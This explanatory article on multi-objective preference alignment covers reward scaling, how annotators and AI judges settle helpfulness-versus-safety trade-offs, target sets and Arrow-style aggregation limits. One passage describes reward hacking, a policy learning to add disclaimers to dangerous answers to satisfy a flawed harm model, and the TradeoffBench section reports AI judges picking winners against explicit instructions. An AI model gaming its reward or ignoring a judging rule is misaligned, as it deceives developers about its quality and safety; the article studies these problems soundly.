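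Differences in scale can be very large. After Bhandari and colleagues trained on harmlessness alone, the average gap between better and worse responses was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.9 on Anthropic's data. These gaps come from DPO, not reward models, but adding them up would cause the same problem. Developers can rescale the scores so that each objective varies equally. Rescaling separately for each type of prompt works less well because it would magnify tiny differences in harmlessness on cooking questions, for example.

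Correlated objectives are harder to fix. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives were strongly correlated with verbosity. Suppose the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence each rise by half a point for every extra paragraph. Since the weights add up to 1, the total also rises by half a point per paragraph, whatever the weights are. ArmoRM removes the correlation by subtracting a suitable multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores. This probably overcorrects when a question needs a long answer.

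Labels for different objectives can also be nearly redundant. On UltraFeedback, the model reached 84.3% accuracy on honesty after training only on instruction-following labels, compared with 82.4% after training on honesty labels. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so the overlap could reflect a halo effect in its scores, a real connection between the two qualities, or both. In either case, a developer paying for both sets of labels would gain little from the second.

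Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score well only because the reward model is wrong. With several reward models, the easiest gains may come from the least accurate one. For example, if a cost model underestimated the harm of answers with disclaimers, the language model could learn to add a disclaimer to every dangerous answer and stay within the limit on harm.

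When trained on data from all three rounds, Safe RLHF's cost model ranked 70% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for its reward model. Among the cost models trained for individual rounds, accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones fell from 96% in the first round to 85% in the second, possibly because the new prompts were harder. Dai and colleagues collected new labels in each round, which gave the models a chance to learn from recent mistakes.

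Developers can check for exploitation by scoring the finished model's responses with reward models that weren't used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* did this for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods, but one of them, Rewards-in-Context, scored much lower than it had with its own reward models, because it had learned to produce responses that suited them.

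## Who sets the trade-off once annotators no longer do

If response A is more helpful and response B is safer, separate labels for helpfulness and safety record both facts but don't show which response training should favour. Annotators who give an overall preference decide this themselves for each pair. If they judge each objective separately instead, somebody else has to set the trade-off.

A developer could leave conflict pairs out of the training data, but that discards useful information. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a method for choosing which pairs to label and on which objective in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. The method keeps a conflict pair if its label is likely to change the model. They report that excluding all conflict pairs can make the trained model worse, and point out that conflicts become harder to avoid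 as a developer adds objectives. Their method still needs a trade-off, and it uses equal weights for the objectives during training.

### Four ways to decide a conflict pair

| Option | How it picks a response | Who does the weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Adds up the scores on each objective, using weights chosen in advance | The developer |
| A limit on one objective | Rules out responses that are too harmful, then takes the most helpful | The developer, by setting the limit |
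| Inferred weights | Finds weights that fit a sample of people's overall choices | The people in the sample, including for pairs they never saw |
| An overall question on conflict pairs only | Asks annotators which response is better | The annotators |

The choice of fixed weights can noticeably change a model's answers. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares how two versions of a model responded to a request for sexually explicit writing. The version trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright. The version trained with a weight of 0.5 also declined to write anything explicit, but offered a romantic scene instead.

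A developer can let others choose the trade-off. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) describes training a family of models with different weights on the objectives, so that each organisation or user can pick a compromise. Alternatives that take less compute, such as picking the nearest existing model or merging two models' parameters, did not reliably match a model trained for the exact weights. Letting users choose makes sense for conciseness but much less for safety, since someone who wants bomb-making instructions would lower the weight on harmlessness.

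A limit suits objectives with a natural minimum. In the serial-killer example, the detailed answer exceeds any reasonable limit on harm, so it loses however helpful it is. In the carpet example, both responses are probably within the limit, so the more helpful one wins even if it involves somewhat worse fumes. The developer uses judgement to define harm and set the limit. Safe RLHF works roughly this way, but it limits average harm, and training adjusts the weight on harm to meet that limit.

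Asking an overall question only on conflict pairs lets annotators weigh the objectives again with modest extra work, but they may not agree. Pan and colleagues found 73 pairs in MultiPref for which all four annotators agreed about which response, if either, was better on each of the three objectives. Annotators picked opposite overall winners in seven of the 23 conflict pairs and in none of the other 50.

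In four of those seven pairs, the annotators who disagreed had also reported the same strength of preference on every objective. They apparently saw the responses the same way but weighed the objectives differently, though some may simply have chosen inconsistently. The sample is small and unusual, since four annotators rarely agree on every objective, but it is some of the most direct evidence that conflict pairs cause disagreement about the overall winner even when people agree on each objective.

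### How much a rule can decide

HUMAINE indicates how many comparisons need a trade-off. Pan and colleagues applied several rules to participants' separate judgements in 30,425 comparisons and checked the results against the same participants' overall choices. An "error" here means that the rule and the participant picked opposite winners, not necessarily that the rule picked the worse model.

Pareto dominance, where one model is better on at least one quality and worse on none, needs no trade-off. It decided 78.0% of comparisons, with the 0.9% error rate mentioned earlier.

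The researchers then declared a partial trade-off, in which each of the four qualities could have any weight from 20% to 40%. A model wins only if it comes out ahead under every permitted set of weights. If three qualities favour one model and the fourth favours the other, the first model always wins, because the three have at least 60% of the weight between them. If two qualities favour one model, one favours the other and the fourth is a tie, each model could have 40% of the weight in its favour, so neither wins.

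Simple equal weights would decide those cases too. The published counts allow a breakdown by type of comparison:

| Participant's separate judgements | Share of comparisons | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Three qualities against one | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tie | 7.3% | About 13% |
| Evenly split, or all tied | 12.2% | No winner under equal weights |

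The partial trade-off therefore added only 2.5 percentage points, and its decisions were riskier than those based on dominance. Using equal weights added more decisions, but these had a much higher error rate. A developer could instead send the two-against-one cases to people for review. These cases made up 8.3% of the winners picked by equal weights but accounted for 54% of the errors.

These error rates probably understate how often the rules are wrong, because participants may have adjusted their separate judgements to match an overall impression. A dataset full of dangerous requests would also presumably have more conflicts.

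Pan and colleagues also tried weights that protect safety, letting trust, ethics and safety have up to 55% of the weight. The rule then no longer picked a winner when that quality favoured one model and the other three favoured the other. This left 238 more comparisons undecided and avoided 14 errors. When participants picked an overall winner in those comparisons, they sided with the other three qualities about 94% of the time. A developer may still have good reasons to protect safety more than these participants did, but can't justify it by saying it reproduces their choices.

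### Inferring the weights

If people find it hard to state weights, a developer can try to infer the weights from their choices. Pan and colleagues tried this separately for each of 80 MultiPref annotators, using up to four of the annotator's earlier conflict pairs.

Suppose an annotator says that one response is much more helpful (+1) but slightly more harmful (−0.5), and prefers it overall. If truthfulness is tied, the weights must satisfy

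$$w_{\text{help}} - 0.5\,w_{\text{harmless}} > 0$$

so helpfulness counts for more than half as much as harmlessness. On another pair, the annotator rejects a response that is slightly more helpful (+0.5) and much more harmful (−1). Helpfulness must then count for less than twice as much as harmlessness. Together, the two choices place the ratio of the weights between 0.5 and 2. That is still too wide to decide a pair where one response is much more helpful and the other much safer, because the answer depends on whether the ratio is above or below 1.

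Across 4,847 later judgements, the inferred weights decided 110 more cases than Pareto dominance did, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. In the new cases where the annotator also chose a winner, the error rate was 15.1%, compared with 0.7% for dominance. The 15.1% rate is much better than guessing, but high for labels meant to represent an annotator's own priorities.

Two annotators' choices didn't fit any set of weights. Using up to eight conflict pairs per annotator didn't help, because the number of annotators who fit no weights rose to four and new decisions fell from 110 to 98. People may make mistakes, or they may care more about safety on some prompts than on others, which one set of weights can't describe.

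Other researchers fit a single model to many people's choices. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a model to write peer reviews, estimated how much each aspect of a review contributed to people's judgements of overall quality. Some weights came out negative, so improving a review on those aspects would have lowered its score. The researchers considered this unreasonable and required the weights to be positive. Negative weights can arise when aspects are strongly correlated, because the data then don't show clearly which one people cared about.

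Wang and colleagues also used overall choices to learn ArmoRM's weights, which vary with the prompt. Both approaches reintroduce overall preferences and their weaknesses. If annotators judge conflict pairs only by the most important objective, as Slovic's work suggests they might, a fitted model will give that objective too much weight. But developers need far fewer overall judgements this way and can inspect the weights before using them.

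### Target sets and the Blackwell winner

Bhatia and colleagues proposed a different way to state a trade-off. The developer specifies a *target set*, which contains every acceptable combination of results.

The example has two driving styles, A for comfort and B for speed. One target set requires at least 40% of people to favour the chosen style over any alternative on comfort, and at least 40% on speed. Another requires at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%, so a higher share on speed can make up for a lower one on comfort, down to 30%.

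To see how this works, suppose that 80% of people find A more comfortable than B, and 80% find B faster than A. Neither style meets either target, because each gets only 20% on its weaker quality. But the car could also switch randomly between them, driving like A half the time and like B the other half. Call this mixture R. When people compare R with A on comfort, R ties while it drives like A and gets 20% while it drives like B:

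$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.35$$

By the same reasoning, R gets 65% on speed against A, and the two figures swap when people compare it with B.

| Style | Lowest result on comfort | Lowest result on speed | Largest shortfall from 40% on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 20 points |
| B | 20% | 50% | 20 points |
| R, an equal mixture | 35% | 35% | 5 points |

R meets the more flexible target, because it always gets at least 30% on each quality and 100% in total. It misses the 40% target, but by less than any other mixture of A and B. Bhatia and colleagues call the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall the *Blackwell winner*, after the mathematician David Blackwell:

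$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\rho\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big)$$

Here $P(\pi,\pi')$ lists the share of people who favour $\pi$ over $\pi'$ on each objective, $S$ is the target set, and $\rho$ measures how far a result is from $S$.

No choice of weights singles out R in this example. A wins if comfort has more than half the weight, B wins if it has less, and every mixture ties if it has exactly half. Bhatia and colleagues proved that a target set can reproduce any choice of weights, but that the reverse isn't true.

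Comparing A and B overall wouldn't reveal the preference for R either. In the original example, most people prefer R to each of them because it is acceptable on both qualities. But 60% of people prefer A to B overall, and the usual assumption about mixtures then implies that R can't beat both. A developer could discover the preference for R by asking people about it directly, but would first have to think of testing R.

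### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving policies, labelled A to E. Fifty people recruited online compared every pair of policies on five criteria: which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. They also chose which policy they would rather ride with overall.

Policy C was the overall favourite. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the weights participants said they gave the criteria. Those averages were nearly equal, from 18% to 22%.

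The researchers had chosen two target sets before collecting the data. These produced two mixtures, R1 and R2. Each mixture switched randomly between policies during a drive. R2 drove like E about 65% of the time and like C about 31%. In a second phase, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies, and 66% preferred R2 to C (p = 0.03). However, 71% preferred C to R1, and 61% preferred E to R1.

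The result for R2 shows that separate comparisons can lead to an option people like better than the overall favourite, but it is weak evidence that they usually will. The researchers tried two mixtures and would have counted a win for either as support, so the p-value should arguably be doubled to about 0.06. The difference between R1 and R2 also shows how much the result depends on the target set. Bhatia and colleagues had no procedure for choosing a good one, and left open whether anyone could automate the choice.

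The method also suits cars better than chatbots, because alternating between two driving styles can give a reasonable ride, but choosing at random whether to answer a dangerous request is not a sensible compromise.

### When an AI judge sets the trade-off

AI models now make many of these comparisons, often using a rubric that lists criteria without saying how to weigh them. Pan and colleagues describe two answers to a question about getting to a university campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is short and recommends a single option. Either answer can win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on the weights. An AI judge that picks one without stating a rule has set the trade-off itself.

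Pan and colleagues introduced TradeoffBench to measure how often this happens. Its tasks are simple, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program can check all five, so the researchers know which pairs are conflict pairs.

In the first test, six openly available models received only the results on each criterion, without the answers themselves. The instructions allowed a winner only if one answer dominated, and explicitly banned weights and majority voting. All six models handled every case of dominance and equality correctly. But on the 1,345 conflict pairs, they still picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

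The researchers then swapped the positions of the answers to see which choices were stable. In all 577 cases where the models picked the same answer both times, that answer had won on more criteria. The models were apparently counting criteria, or doing something very similar, although they had been instructed not to.

In a related test, three models that reason before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the instructions leave out. When GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, judged the full answers under a rubric that didn't mention trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflict pairs. In 119 of those, it gave no reason for favouring one side of the conflict.

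The AI judge also seems to have relied heavily on counting how many criteria favoured each answer. It picked a winner only 5% of the time when one criterion favoured each answer, but 96% of the time when four criteria favoured one answer and one favoured the other. Splitting one quality into several criteria can therefore give it extra weight with an AI judge, as it can in a questionnaire for people.

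A clear rule solves this problem, but it does not settle disagreements about which response is better on each objective. On the 23 MultiPref conflict pairs where four people agreed about every objective, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements even when told to leave conflicts undecided. In those 16, it followed the rule correctly but judged that one response dominated where the four people saw a conflict.

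TradeoffBench uses artificial tasks and probably contains more conflicts than ordinary data. The test with full answers changed the output format as well as the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. But the remedy takes little work, since developers can have the AI judge each criterion and let a simple program combine the results. This at least forces them to write the rule down.

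### Combining criteria without a common scale

Grant agencies have a similar problem, since reviewers score each proposal on several criteria and then overall. In *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Heesen (2022) argues that biased weighing is very hard to avoid. One kind of bias occurs when a single criterion always decides the result and the others only break ties. Another occurs when two proposals with identical scores on every criterion receive different overall scores.

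Heesen's argument uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting, with criteria in place of voters. It sets four conditions for a fair way of combining scores:

1. It works for any combination of scores.
2. A proposal that is better on every criterion ranks higher.
3. No single criterion always decides.
4. The ranking of two proposals depends only on the scores of those two.

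With three or more proposals, no method meets all four conditions if scores on different criteria aren't comparable. Counting criteria, as the AI judges seemed to do, shows what can go wrong:

| Objective | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Harmlessness | B | C | A |
| Honesty | C | A | B |

Response A beats B on two of the three objectives, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A reward model can't learn this pattern, because no three scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

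The theorem doesn't apply if scores are comparable, so that a point of helpfulness is worth a known amount of harmlessness. A weighted average then meets all four conditions. Heesen doubts that grant reviewers' scores can be compared this way. Reward models' scores have the same problem, since developers train the models on separate comparisons for each objective, which don't show how much of one objective is worth how much of another. Developers choose that amount themselves when they set the weights.

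The theorem applies both to reviewers who weigh the criteria in their heads and to a formula that combines scores, so it doesn't favour either separate or overall questions. It also shows only that some combinations of scores cause trouble, not that they are common.

Heesen offers a practical test for missing criteria. If a reviewer has a good reason to rank two proposals with identical scores differently, there should be a criterion for that reason. Likewise, an annotator who keeps preferring one of two responses that have the same label on every objective may be using a quality that the questionnaire leaves out.

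The US National Institutes of Health uses no formula and tells grant reviewers to weigh the criteria as they see fit. Prejudice could affect how they do this, but a study that Heesen cites looked for bias against Black applicants at this step and mostly didn't find it.

### Who should do the weighing

Part of the argument for overall preferences is that more people have a say when annotators weigh the objectives themselves. Reasonable people disagree about how much help to give up for safety, and a developer's staff are a small and unusual group.

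How strong this argument is depends on what annotators are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help the developer find something out, such as whether a medical claim is true or what a community finds offensive.
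- **Authority.** Annotators represent the public, and the developer has reason to follow their decisions even when it disagrees.

Only the authority role gives annotators a right to set the trade-off. Coyne argues that this role requires the annotators to be a random or representative group and the developer to leave their decisions alone. A developer can't claim that annotators speak for the public while removing those who disagree with its researchers.

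Most existing projects don't meet these conditions. OpenAI's researchers wrote that in an early RLHF project they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreement with them. The BeaverTails team also chose annotators whose labels on a test matched its own. Asking annotators chosen this way for overall preferences gives the public very little say.

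It also matters which members of the public a developer consults. Petrova and colleagues found that the language model Magistral Medium ranked first overall among Americans aged 18 to 34, but among people aged 55 or over it ranked fifth for Americans and tenth for Britons. On average, a model's rank shifted by 2.8 places between age groups, 1.5 between political affiliations and 1.3 between ethnic groups. A mostly young group of annotators could therefore set a different trade-off from a representative one.

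Coyne's distinction also affects how to interpret agreement rates. If annotators extend the developer's views, disagreement is a sign of error, and the higher agreement that Dai and colleagues found on separate questions is a clear improvement. But if they represent the public, their disagreement over conflict pairs may be what the developer needs to know, and a questionnaire that removes it hides a real difference of opinion.

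Those who favour separate labels reply that overall preferences hide how annotators weigh the objectives. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, who also have to balance conflicting principles. For example, a tired user who can't concentrate might want a reply that is accurate, refers them to a doctor and doesn't frighten them. Annotators who rank these aims differently will choose different replies, but the developer sees only the choices. Annotators also lack the system of precedent and review that judges work within, and a trained model can repeat an annotator's priorities in millions of conversations.

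Buyl and colleagues found that annotators in Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF had a lot of freedom and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that reward models could learn annotators' priorities closely, but language models trained with RLHF didn't necessarily adopt them. So even if annotators weigh the objectives themselves, the finished model may not weigh them the same way.

With separate labels, a developer can write down the trade-off and others can criticise it, though outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes it. A harmlessness weight of 0.5 means little without the scale of the scores and the definition of harm. Examples of response pairs where the objectives conflict, with the response that the rule favours, would be much more informative.

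Coyne recommends separating the objectives because different questions call for different annotators, and accepts that this leaves conflicts unresolved. Who should resolve these conflicts depends on the subject. Developers have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, which supports letting them decide matters of style. Letting developers decide also makes clear who is responsible for any harm. On politically controversial questions, Coyne thinks a representative group has a better claim to decide.

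Different people could judge each objective, as suggested earlier, and a representative panel could decide conflicts between helpfulness and safety. This seems better than letting one side do all the weighing. Separate labels make this division possible because they show which pairs need the panel's attention.

The developer would still have to decide what to ask the panel. In one of Coyne's sample questions, community representatives are asked how they would "weigh the importance of helpfulness and harmfulness". But in the driving study, the weights people stated pointed to policy C, while most people in the second phase preferred R2. It would probably be better for a panel to judge actual conflict pairs than to choose weights in the abstract.
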